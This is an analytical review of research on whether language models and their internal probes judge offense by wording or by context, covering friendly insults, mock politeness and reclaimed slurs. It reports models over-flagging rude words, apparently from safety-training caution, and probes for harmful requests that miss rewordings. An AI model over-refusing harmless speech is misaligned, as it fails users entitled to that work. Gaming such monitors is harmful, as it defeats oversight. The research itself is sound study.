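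They conclude that information about the toxicity of the input helps a model write less toxic text. That may be right, but skipping a layer also removes whatever it contributes to grammar and meaning, and a damaged model might swear more for reasons unrelated to its toxicity signal. The difference between profanity and threats suggests that if these layers do supply information the model uses, it is probably mostly information about rude words.

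Training a model to be less toxic may be just as imprecise. Waldis and colleagues examined versions of three models that other researchers had detoxified with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two responses over the other. The training reduced toxicity, but it also removed a good deal of information from the hidden states, particularly in the upper layers. The probes became worse even at predicting the number of words in the prompt. A drop in a toxicity probe's accuracy after this kind of training therefore doesn't show that the training targeted toxicity.

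### The form of a request

A toxicity probe could also respond to something other than the offense or the rude word. Research on harmful requests gives an example. It applies to offensiveness only by analogy, since asking how to build a bomb differs from insulting someone, but the probes work the same way and researchers train them on similarly convenient data.

In *False Sense of Security*, probes classified familiar kinds of request almost perfectly but failed on new datasets. The table shows the percentage of new requests that probes classified correctly after training on one harmless set, Alpaca, and one harmful set, BeaverTailsEval.

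| Model | New harmless requests (Dolly) | New harmful requests (HarmBench) | New harmful requests (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.4 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

These probes caught far fewer than half of the harmful requests, which is the share a coin toss would catch, because they classified most unfamiliar requests as harmless. When trained on a different set of harmful requests, ForbiddenQuestions, they caught at most about 15%. Model size made no consistent difference, since probes on Qwen2.5 72B caught more of the harmful requests than those on Qwen2.5 7B, but probes on Llama 3.1 70B caught fewer than those on Llama 3.1 8B.

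One likely reason is the grammar of the training data. Alpaca consists largely of instructions, and ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, of questions. A probe could separate the two sets almost perfectly by telling questions from instructions, but it would then classify harmful instructions as harmless. The results of rewording requests fit this explanation. When GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content of AdvBench requests with harmless content but kept their structure, the probe for Qwen2.5 14B correctly classified only 26% of them as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests, the figure rose to almost 100%. For Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 24% to 83%.

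The replacement step may have caused some of the probes' errors. GPT-4o was told to substitute harmless words that sound or look like the originals, and one of the examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some of the cleaned requests may have been odd enough to confuse any classifier, and paraphrasing could have fixed the odd wording as well as changing the structure. Even so, the recovery after paraphrasing was large enough to make it hard to believe that these probes had learned much about harm.

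Toxic language also has patterns of this kind. English speakers tend to hear "you" plus a noun as an insult, even when the noun is a neutral one like "theoretician". A probe could learn that pattern and pass a test on unfamiliar insults without registering the relationship between speaker and listener.

The probes also reacted to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". This is the nearest equivalent to friends calling each other "idiot", but it is easier in one respect. The phrase "Python process" immediately makes the meaning of "kill" clear, whereas a reader may have to remember from several sentences earlier that two people are friends. However, the probes' training had not penalised them for reacting to "kill". A probe trained on both harmful and harmless uses of such words might have learned the difference,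 if the hidden states contain it.

The models may well contain information about harmfulness that the probes miss. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of them, including the HarmBench and AdvBench requests that the probes had missed. The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in the probes, not in the models' comprehension. But this test used ordinary harmful and harmless requests, not the ones with misleading words or structures, so it doesn't establish that the models would have judged those harder cases correctly.

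They also plotted the hidden states and found that the harmful requests clustered with their cleaned versions. Such a plot shows only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, so two groups can overlap in it and still differ clearly in a direction with less variation.

### How far vocabulary alone can go

If probes can succeed using word choice alone, it helps to know how much information the words carry. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated several well-known probing experiments without a language model. The experiments replaced hidden states with an average of the text's static embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed set of numbers. Averaging discards word order, so anything a probe finds in the result must come from the choice of words.

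Sofroniew and colleagues extracted emotion directions from stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion, so that the directions would capture more than the emotion words. Those stories weren't public, so for one experiment Barenholtz used stories about 12 emotions that someone else had generated with the same instructions. Classifying the stories by their averaged static embeddings gave the right emotion for 41% to 51% of them, compared with 8% for random guessing. The AUC for separating one emotion from the rest was 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the chance that a random story with the emotion scores higher than a random story without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

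A story about grief contains words associated with grief even if the word "grief" never appears. Barenholtz confirmed this on human-written comments, where removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the scores by only about 0.01.

Barenholtz didn't test toxicity, but the same problem surely applies. Researchers who want to show that a probe detects more than swearing often remove the swear words from the test. Hostile comments without them still tend to mention stupidity, disgust or certain groups of people, and a probe can rely on those cues. Success on such comments shows that the probe doesn't need profanity, but leaves open whether its output depends on who is speaking.

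Language models did better than static embeddings on several of Barenholtz's tests. In separating sentences about pain from other sentences, for example, the language models scored 0.91 to 1.00 and the static embeddings scored 0.85 to 0.88. Static embeddings are a weak proxy for what a model could learn about words, so the gap isn't necessarily due to context.

In *Structured but Silent*, linear probes correctly identified the capability a request calls for 79% of the time on deceptive requests designed to mislead a word counter. A classifier using short phrases and another using sentence embeddings from a separate model were each right about 62% of the time. The capability a request calls for has little to do with offensiveness, but the result shows that the failures in *False Sense of Security* aren't inevitable, because a linear probe with suitable labels can find information that isn't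 apparent from the wording.

### A reading that rises and falls

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to train probes for abstract concepts on data where other features of the text wouldn't reveal the label. For the concept of ambition, they used sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write a pair of texts from each, one with ambition and one without. In one pair, a character confidently announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year," and another posts with certainty, "I need the followers to see this." The two texts share a structure and a topic, so neither of those features should reveal the label.

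Vocabulary alone still revealed most of the information about ambition. Llama 3 8B first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, before any attention. When Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the embeddings over a text, a probe detected ambition with 87% accuracy. The last token's embedding was useless on its own, as expected, because it represents only a single word or full stop. By the middle layers, the last token's representation contained enough information about the rest of the text for a probe to reach 91%.

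The two methods gave different results on longer texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which ambition appears only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. They ran the probe after every word. When it was applied to the latest token's hidden state, its average output rose above 0.5 during the ambitious sentences and dropped below 0.5 afterwards. This pattern disappeared when the probe was applied to a running average of all the hidden states so far, because two ambitious sentences barely change the mean of a whole story.

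The probe's output clearly depends on more than an accumulated list of words, but this is weaker evidence of sensitivity to context than it seems. The words change when the ambition does, so the output of a probe that reacted only to the last dozen words would also rise and fall. The quick drop is useful in a monitor for ambition but could be a fault in a monitor for offense. If a story's opening line says that Maya and her friend met at school, that line must still affect the output when somebody says "idiot" twenty sentences later.

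### Same words, different reading

Comparisons of the same words in different contexts provide better evidence. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model than most that outside researchers can inspect internally, Sofroniew and colleagues compared pairs of messages that differ by one word. In one pair, a user says a ten-year marriage has been really "hard" or really "good" lately, then describes a big anniversary party. In the early layers, the happiness signal differed at "hard" and "good" but hardly at all during the party description. In the late layers, some of the difference carried over into the identically worded description, and the signal differed markedly just before the model's reply.

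Negation gave a similar result. Whether a user wrote about feeling an emotion or not feeling it, the early layers gave about the same reading at the emotion word. By the late layers, the reading had dropped nearly to zero for the user who didn't feel it. This is quite close to what a model would have to do under Terkourafi's account of rude expressions, in which a word brings its usual meaning and the context then overrides that meaning.

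Judging offense also requires the model to keep track of people. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions and are both mentioned again later. When a word such as "her" referred back to the calm person, the reading for calm rose in the later layers and the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. A model that can retrieve this information could plausibly also retrieve who is friends with whom.

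They also report a separate representation for what they call deflected emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make someone angry. This might help detect polite hostility, where the wording shows little of the hostility. But neither anger nor hidden anger is the same as offense, since people can insult each other by accident or be furious without offending anyone.

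Another of their experiments shows how a contextual probe can look better than it is. They trained a probe to detect the emotion a character is in throughout a conversation, whether or not the character shows it at that moment. On new dialogues of the same types, it picked the right one of 15 emotions between 39% and 83% of the time, against about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. A probe trained on a few hundred scenes about friends and strangers could easily have the same problem.

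Sarcasm is closer to offense, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a positive word had a less pleasant reading after bad news than after good news. They built the direction used for these readings from single words, by averaging the output-matrix rows for 50 very pleasant words and subtracting the average for 50 very unpleasant ones. A direction built only from vocabulary can therefore still give a reading that depends on context, because the hidden states it is applied to already contain some of that context. The same could be true of toxicity directions built from a list of bad words, though the list alone isn't enough to tell.

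The choice of layer makes it even less clear whether the reading reflects sarcasm or only the bad news. Liu and colleagues took the reading at the final layer, along a direction made from output words, where a low reading roughly means that the model predicts unpleasant words will follow.

A speaker's intention may be easier to separate from the mood of a text. In a harder version of Kwon's test, people mention something they have made without stating whether they want recognition or criticism. They say it is "a birthday present for my mom", which implies that they would like appreciation, or that it's "going in my portfolio", which implies that they would welcome criticism. Probes for the implied wish scored 0.87 to 0.95 across six models and 0.93 on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, while a word-count classifier scored 0.65.

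This is perhaps the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to find offense in hidden states, because readers often have to infer friendliness, as they do offense. But presents for mothers belong to private life and portfolios to working life, so a direction that separated private from professional settings might score just as well without representing what the person wants. Setting matters to offense, since "you idiot" is riskier in a meeting than in a kitchen. It isn't enough to tell whether a remark is offensive, though, because people also have friends at work and cruel relatives at home.

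Most of these results place contextual information fairly late in the model. *False Sense of Security* is a partial exception, as its probes did about equally badly on new data at the first, middle and last layers. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026) tested how models interpret nonverbal replies, such as a shrug. Models chose among five interpretations, and their confidence in all five stayed low in the early layers and began to rise only in the middle and later ones. In some cases the models gave a high probability to a wrong interpretation, and they often preferred one that oversimplified what the person meant.

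A model's confidence in an answer shows when it is ready to choose, but the information behind the choice may be present earlier. Still, the timing suggests another explanation for the decline in probe performance that Waldis and colleagues found after the first third of the layers. They suggest that the lower layers compute rich information and the upper layers lose some of it while converting it into output words. Another possibility is that later layers adjust the early, word-based signal to fit the context. A probe that has to predict Perspective's scores would then do worse in later layers because the hidden states had become a better guide to offense. This can't be the whole explanation, since the half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts offer little context to adjust to. But the possibility is a reason not to choose a layer for a toxicity probe simply because the probe matches Perspective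 best there.

### Several directions for one concept

Work on rhetorical questions suggests that a model may have several toxicity signals, whereas the discussion so far assumes one that responds either to words or to context. Yao and colleagues used two collections of questions that people had labelled as rhetorical or genuine, with about 5,000 from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on either collection were moderately good at recognising rhetorical questions in the other, with an AUC of around 0.7 to 0.8.

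The directions from the two collections had little in common, although researchers often take this kind of transfer as a sign that a probe has found the concept itself. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically 0.2 to 0.4. When applied to the same texts, they also ranked different ones as the most rhetorical.

To see why, Yao and colleagues read the Reddit paragraphs that each direction in Qwen3 32B ranked highest. The direction derived from Reddit data tended to give high ranks to long arguments built around rhetorical questions, as when a writer asks "But what does it accomplish?" and answers "Nothing." The direction derived from Twitter data tended to give high ranks to short, abrupt questions. The paragraph it ranked third began "Wait, what?" The one it ranked second, which the Reddit direction ranked 146th, consisted of genuine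 questions about a dispute over visitation rights, and people had labelled it as not rhetorical.

The Twitter direction seems to respond more to a question's form, and the Reddit direction more to its role in an argument. Both are in the same model and would pass an ordinary accuracy test. Yao and colleagues base this contrast on a few examples and a comparison of paragraph lengths. The top 1% of paragraphs averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction, which is consistent with their reading but doesn't prove it.

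If toxicity is similar, whether the toxicity direction follows words or context may depend on how the probe was trained. A probe trained on isolated comments might rank the remark from Maya's friend near the top, while one trained on whole conversations, with labels from people who had read them, might put the colleague's "How brave of you to wear that" there instead. The two could get nearly the same score on a benchmark of ordinary abuse, where rude words and hostility go together. Comparing the texts that each ranks highest would be an easy way to find out which kind of probe a researcher has.

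## What models judge when the context changes

Suppose a language model reads the scenes with Maya's friend and the driver and judges that only the driver's "You absolute idiot" is offensive. The insult is the same in both scenes, so the model's answers must differ because of the rest of the text. The model has therefore computed something that distinguishes the two uses, even if a toxicity probe scores them the same. Researchers can also collect verdicts from models whose hidden states they can't inspect.

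A correct verdict doesn't show what the model computed, since it may only have detected the word "friend" in the text. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the crucial step may happen there, long after the insult, and not show up in the hidden states where a researcher looks for toxicity. A wrong verdict is even weaker evidence of what the model computed, because Gekhman and colleagues found that a model's hidden states can contain a right answer that it never gives.

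### One remark, two contexts

"Your English is very good" is a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student, but it can be an insult when a white man says it to a non-white colleague. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a test from such reversals in *COBRA Frames*. They took 1,000 remarks from a website where people report microaggressions, which are small slights that often sound like compliments or advice. GPT-3.5 wrote two contexts for nearly every remark, one meant to make it offensive and one meant to make it harmless. Three people judged the results, and the test used the 344 combinations of remark and context on which all three agreed.

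Zhou and colleagues also trained a model, CHARM, on about 31,000 examples in which GPT-3.5 had explained how a remark might offend in a particular situation. A version given only the remark necessarily scored 50.0%, because it couldn't give different answers for the two contexts. With the context, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 66.5% and the 11-billion-parameter version scored 71.4%. The abstract gives the drop without context as 29%, which must be relative, since the gap is only 17 to 21 percentage points.

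GPT-3.5 also had the context but scored only 55.2%, because it labelled almost everything offensive. In one example, a professor tells a student in class, "Wow! You're so articulate!!" GPT-3.5's explanation was that the remark implied something about people of colour, although the context didn't mention anyone's race.

Accuracy mixes up how well a model tells the two contexts apart with how readily it calls anything offensive. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates them:

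$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of offensive cases that the model flags, *F* is the share of harmless cases it flags, and *z* converts each share to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. A *d′* of 0 means that the model can't tell the contexts apart at all. The published accuracy and recall are enough to work out the rest:

| Model | Offensive cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Accuracy | *d′* |
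|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM 3B without context | 72.3% | 72.3% | 50.0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.4% | 89.0% | 55.2% | 1.3 |
| CHARM 3B | 98.8% | 65.8% | 66.5% | 1.9 |
| CHARM 11B | 96.5% | 53.7% | 71.4% | 1.7 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy was barely above chance, but its *d′* suggests that it was fairly sensitive to context. It also had a very low threshold for calling something offensive. The *d′* estimate is rough because GPT-3.5 missed only one offensive case, and a second miss would have lowered it to about 1.0. The low threshold may come partly from the task, since Zhou and colleagues suspect that information in their prompts led GPT-3.5 to read too much into the remarks.

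Their contexts varied the situation, the speaker and the listener together, while *Your spouse needs professional help* varied only the relationship between speaker and listener. Annotators made 12,236 judgements, covering 49 relationships, about whether a message would offend the listener or make them uncomfortable. They noted that "you are so dumb" is probably a joke between siblings or best friends but inappropriate in many other relationships. After training on these judgements, the best model scored an F1 of 0.70 at spotting inappropriate messages, compared with 0.40 for random guessing. Perspective, which isn't given the relationship, scored 0.16 and caught fewer than one in ten inappropriate messages.

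The model did poorly on messages between friends and between siblings, even though these relationships had some of the most training examples. The researchers point to the complicated boundary between teasing and hurting, but part of the reason is that few messages between friends are inappropriate, and F1 tends to be low when the category being detected is rare.

Their test of unfamiliar relationships is more informative. When they left every family relationship out of the training data, the model judged family messages poorly. It also did poorly on social relationships, such as friends and neighbours, when those were left out, but much better on workplace relationships. The researchers think it had mostly learned which topics suit which relationship. That would explain why an employee shouldn't ask the boss about last night's date, but not why your sister can call you dumb without offending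 you.

### People with a history

A label like "sister" leaves out most of what matters about a relationship, since some sisters haven't spoken in years. In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) gave the same conversation two different backstories. In one example, a mother tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me." Depending on the backstory, this may sound like grief or an attempt to control her daughter.

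The conversations were between friends, relatives or partners. GPT-4 wrote them, along with a sympathetic and an unsympathetic backstory for one speaker in each. Human participants rated 120 conversations, and each participant saw only one kind of backstory. The unsympathetic backstory lowered participants' sympathy for the speaker by 0.92 standard deviations and raised their ratings of the speaker as a problematic communicator by 0.55. It affected their ratings of individual remarks less, by 0.23.

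Three models then rated how problematic each remark was on a four-point scale. The table gives their F1 scores against the human ratings, in percent.

| Model | Backstory | Remark alone | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sympathetic | 43.6 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | Unsympathetic | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Sympathetic | 42.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
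| Llama 4 Maverick | Unsympathetic | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sympathetic | 42.7 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unsympathetic | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

Including the rest of the conversation generally helped. The sympathetic backstory made no significant difference for any model, but the unsympathetic one made Llama and Gemini much worse. With the unsympathetic backstory, both models rated remarks as more problematic than people did, Llama by a quarter of a point on average. This contradicts Shen and colleagues' suggestion that the two models may have treated an emotional backstory as an excuse for harmful remarks. Instead, the models seem to have rated too many of the speaker's remarks as problematic because the backstory described a difficult person.

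All three models are now well behind the best ones. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how high any model could score. The conversations were also about conflict, so they don't show how a model would handle two people who insult each other for fun.

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* compared jokes between friends with jokes from a boss to a subordinate, from a subordinate to a boss, and between people with no stated relationship, which helps separate the effect of closeness from that of power. The models were more lenient towards jokes between friends, so the relationship can change their response even when the words stay the same. This doesn't show that they judge offense accurately. A model that excused every joke from a friend would produce the same pattern, but it would wrongly excuse a friend who keeps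 joking about your stammer.

### Polite words, hostile meaning

In 2025, the linguists Marta Andersson and Dan McIntyre tested mock politeness more directly in an exploratory study, "Can ChatGPT recognize impoliteness?" (*Journal of Pragmatics*). According to *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), they found that ChatGPT had moderate success with irony, metaphor and indirect speech but had trouble with subtle social cues.

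In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) asked six models to label 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. About 60 came from real sources such as television dramas and interviews, and the rest were simulated. The prompts gave instructions alone or added one example of each category, definitions of the categories, or both. The table shows the percentage of dialogues labelled correctly.

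| Model | Instructions only | Examples | Definitions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81 | 70 | 78 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Qwen Max | 72 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| Qwen Turbo | 78 | 87 | 78 | 87 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 86 | 81 | 91 | 86 |
| Kimi K2 | 82 | 78 | 85 | 88 |

Zhang and colleagues break the results down by category only for Kimi. It correctly labelled 28 to 31 impolite dialogues under every prompt, assuming that the published percentages refer to the whole set of 100. Its typical mistake was to take mock politeness for real politeness, as it did in 8 to 10 dialogues when the prompt had no definitions. That would be around a quarter or more of the mock polite dialogues if the categories are about the same size. Kimi made this mistake less often when the prompt included definitions.

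Definitions alone raised the overall score of only three models and lowered it for two, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that theoretical knowledge significantly improves recognition. With 100 dialogues, a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

Some of the items also may not test context well. In one, friends greet a latecomer by calling his arrival an enormous mark of respect to the barbecue restaurant. The praise is so exaggerated that a reader can spot the sarcasm without knowing anything about the friends. In another, an interviewer asks an actor whether he would play an ugly character. The actor laughs and agrees, and the interviewer says, "That's great." This is labeled mock politeness, but neither person clearly attacks the other.

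A harder test from October 2026 uses *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese drama about rivalry among an emperor's consorts. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant after just a few days. Everyone in the hall knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark implies that the child may not be his. The empress understands this, but a less astute consort takes the remark as sincere praise.

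Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, built 1,592 questions about such scenes from 47 hours of an expert's commentary. Models had to choose the speaker's real intention, choose what a particular listener privately concluded, describe how every listener reacted, and label the remark as genuinely polite, mock polite or openly impolite. These are some of the scores, in percent:

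| Model | Speaker's intention | One listener's conclusion | Every listener's reaction | Politeness label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5 | 78.8 | 53.3 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 50.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.4 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 32.1 |

Guessing would score 25% on the first two tasks and 33% on the label. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model in 2025, so newer models have improved enormously at recognising politeness that attacks. They have improved much less at describing how each person in the room takes it, which is closer to what offense means here. (A language model graded these descriptions, and the absolute scores depend somewhat on which model did the grading.)

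It is less clear how much of this success depends on context. On a separate set of questions, adding the full scene to the dialogue raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy only slightly, from 62.0% to 65.7%. The drama is also famous, and Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy dropped from 67.9% to 58.2% when Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names but kept the dialogue and relationships. Some of its correct answers had apparently depended on recognising the characters, perhaps from online discussions of them.

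When Kang and colleagues defined mock politeness in the prompt, the scores of all three models they tested this way fell by 5 to 16 points. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, but most of the questions in this test asked what someone meant or understood, and a definition doesn't help much with that. Adding an excerpt from the expert's commentary raised the scores by 16 to 20 points. The excerpt nearly gives away the answer, so the gain mainly shows that the models can use an interpretation once they have it, though they often can't work one out themselves.

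### Missing knowledge or misplaced caution

A model that misjudges a remark may lack the social knowledge to interpret it. Or it may have that knowledge, but safety training may have taught it to treat rude words as a warning sign in any situation. Such a model could correctly represent that Maya and her friend are joking and still call "idiot" offensive.

Missing knowledge, or a failure to apply it, is the better explanation for the errors with mock politeness. Caution about rude words can't explain them, because Kimi accepted polite wording at face value, and a model too quick to see harm would have made the opposite mistake.

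Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 338 worked examples, followed by several rounds of reinforcement learning and further training on the same material. Its score on the multiple-choice questions rose from 36.8% to 67.0%. So few examples are unlikely to teach a model how people behave, so they may have brought out knowledge it already had. But the test scenes shared characters and a court setting with the training scenes, so the model may have learned as much about the habits of that court as about mock politeness. It improved by only about 0.5 to 6 points on other tests of sarcasm and implied meaning, and its descriptions of listeners' reactions hardly improved at all.

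Some evidence on rude words fits the caution explanation. In *Please note that I'm just an AI*, Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024) tested sixteen widely used models and found that most failed to distinguish offensive from inoffensive online language. The models relied too heavily on profanity and failed to recognise stereotypes. Safety training could produce that reliance on profanity, but so could ordinary training on text in which swearing and hostility usually occur together.

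Safety training may also make a model reluctant to accuse anyone. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026) describes earlier research in which ChatGPT did poorly at detecting unintentional insults. The researchers called its behaviour "hyperconservative" because it avoided strong claims about what a speaker intended, even when there were clues. Such caution would make a model miss offense, so knowing that a model has had safety training isn't enough to predict which type of error it will make.

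In the paper's own experiment, ChatGPT was given real arguments over parking spaces, one turn at a time, and replied to each turn. As the abuse continued, its replies became ruder, but it often implied insults instead of stating them openly. Writing an insult without rude words takes some knowledge of how polite language can hurt, so the replies suggest that safety training had suppressed the vocabulary of insults more than the ability to insult. They are only indirect evidence about judgement, since a model might imitate sarcasm without being able to identify it when asked.

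Shen and colleagues' results suggest that models don't always err on the side of caution. The researchers also asked the models whether each remark would make the listener feel better, worse or the same. Except for Gemini with the unsympathetic backstory, the models expected listeners to feel better than human raters expected them to. These conversations mostly contained subtle hostility, though, so a model could underestimate how hurtful these remarks are and still overreact to the word "idiot".

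On balance, models fail on polite attacks mostly because they lack the relevant knowledge or don't use it, and newer models fail far less often. Caution could explain their failures on friendly insults, but these studies don't separate its effect from other causes.

Asking for ratings instead of verdicts would be the simplest way to isolate the effect of caution. Suppose a model calls "You absolute idiot" offensive whether a driver or a friend says it. If it rates the driver's remark at 0.95 and the friend's at 0.70, it can tell them apart, but its threshold for calling a remark offensive is too low. If it rates both at 0.95, either it lacks the relevant knowledge or its caution has completely overridden that knowledge.

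Comparing a model before and after safety training would help separate those two possibilities. Models without such training are often bad at answering questions, so a researcher could compare the probabilities each version assigns to "Maya laughed" and "Maya went quiet" as continuations of the story. If both versions assign a higher probability to "Maya laughed", but only the safety-trained one labels the remark offensive when asked, the training has changed the verdict but not the knowledge. If neither version assigns a higher probability to Maya laughing than to the pedestrian laughing, the knowledge is probably missing.

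A researcher could then use the model's hidden states to find where the verdict goes wrong. They would train a probe to distinguish friendly insults from hostile ones, then weaken the direction that controls refusals. If the probe indicated a friendly insult both before and after this change, but the verdict on Maya's friend became correct only afterward, the model would have already represented the friendship, and its tendency to refuse would have kept that information out of the answer.

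## Reclaimed slurs: community judgements and model decisions

The stories about Maya work as tests because the text says who is speaking. How people take a reclaimed slur often depends on whether the speaker belongs to the group it targets, which the text may not state. A gay man who greets his friends online with a slur for gay men has no reason to mention that he is gay, because they already know. Software that receives only his post has to classify it without that information.

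### One word, two uses

Philosophers disagree about what happens to a slur's meaning when members of the targeted group start using it for themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* summarises the main accounts. Robin Jeshion holds that the slur gains an additional meaning, much as "mouth" can mean part of a face or part of a river. In what she calls pride reclamation, as with "queer", the word expresses pride in belonging to the group, and speakers present it as an acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, as with the n-word, it expresses camaraderie among members, who still treat it as an unacceptable way to refer to the group.

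Claudia Bianchi's echoic account explains reclaimed slurs without assigning them a new meaning. The speaker echoes the bigot's word in a setting that makes clear that they reject the attitude behind it, much as a sarcastic person repeats an opinion to mock it. Bianchi distinguishes friendly uses, which have no political purpose, from deliberate attempts to subvert the slur.

The two accounts suggest looking for different things inside a language model. If Jeshion is right, the model has to distinguish between meanings, and its hidden state at the slur could shift towards the friendly one. If Bianchi is right, the slur keeps its hostile meaning, so a high toxicity reading at that word would accurately reflect the word's meaning. The speaker's rejection of the hostility would have to appear in some other signal, and a researcher who looked only at the toxicity reading would miss what makes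 the remark harmless.

Neither account fully explains who may use a reclaimed slur. If the friendly meaning is an ordinary second meaning, it isn't obvious why outsiders can't use it too. The echoic account explains this more easily, since listeners have less reason to believe that an outsider rejects the hostility. But it seems to imply that a trusted outsider may use the word, whereas both people interviewed about the n-word for *IYKYK* wanted only group members to use it.

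### Insults among drag performers

In drag, "reading" means aiming witty and often cutthroat mock insults at a fellow performer, as *Haute couture?* (2023) explains. The article examines the reading challenge on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, a reality television contest. Its full title includes the line "Haute couture? More like haute glue!", which a list of rude words would not flag.

McKinnon (2017), in *The use of 'reading' as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness*, studied how four drag queens talked backstage. Outsiders might have taken their remarks as real insults, but the performers judged them positively because they valued "building a thick skin" against hostility from both LGBT and non-LGBT people. Ritual insults need to be safe, but insults that couldn't hurt would be poor practice for handling real ones. Knowing only that the words would hurt if a stranger said them is therefore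 not enough to tell whether a remark is reading or abuse.

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Jigsaw's Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. This comparison doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, since any account can contain both rude and harmless tweets. But they also read the tweets and found conventionally offensive words that meant something else in LGBTQ speech. One drag queen wrote of another performer's television appearance, "So proud of this bitch." Perspective also gave low scores to some racist tweets by white supremacists. One would expect both kinds of error from a detector of rude words. Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since then, so the exact scores may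 have changed.

Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, use the same example to argue that offensiveness lies in the relations between people, including people who see a message not meant for them. On Twitter, a joke between two drag queens also reaches strangers who don't know how they usually talk. Even within the community, a newcomer may mistake the joke for malice. Díaz and colleagues therefore look for both shared understanding and consent.

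They then point out that understanding and consent aren't enough to make a slur harmless. Two homophobes can bond by swapping slurs about gay people without either taking offense, but the slurs harm a group that isn't in the conversation. This matters for any test based on friendship, because a model whose offense signal fell whenever close friends exchanged slurs would treat the homophobes' conversation like the drag queens'.

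Classifiers also flag queer slang that contains no slur. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann et al., 2025) tested two classifiers on 3,405 harmless examples of more than 500 slang terms, collected from subtitles, Reddit and podcasts. The classifier that helps to filter Dolma, a dataset for training language models, flagged 7.81% as toxic, and a version of HateBERT, a hate speech detector, flagged 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some other terms scored about as high, including "drag family" and "throw shade", which come from drag slang historically associated with African-American and Latine communities.

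All of these examples are harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would get a perfect result. The figures measure how often the classifiers raise false alarms, but not how well they separate harmless uses from harmful ones. Still, as with Perspective, false alarms in a training-data filter remove examples of harmless use. When Veloso and colleagues trained a small OLMo model further on their examples, its score on a test of anti-queer bias improved for every group. However, that test measures stereotypes about queer people, not whether the model interprets their insults correctly.

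### What community members decided

To find out what the targeted groups want, *IYKYK* used 100 texts for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (here a slur for gay men) and the b-word ("bitch"). About half came from Twitter and most of the rest from Dynahate, a dataset made to improve hate speech detection. The sample includes only texts that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic or not toxic, so it leaves out texts with middling scores.

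Twenty-one people completed the task, each judging a word that targets a group they belong to. Six judged the n-word, but the paper is inconsistent about the other two words. One passage gives nine annotators for the f-word and six for the b-word, while the tables show 600 answers per question for the f-word and 900 for the b-word. Each annotator judged 100 texts, so the tables' figures mean six people judged the f-word and nine judged the b-word. The researchers recruited all 21 annotators from the AI research networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, and don't claim that they represent their communities.

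The annotators saw only the text. They said whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech, first assuming the author belonged to the group and then assuming the author didn't.

To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

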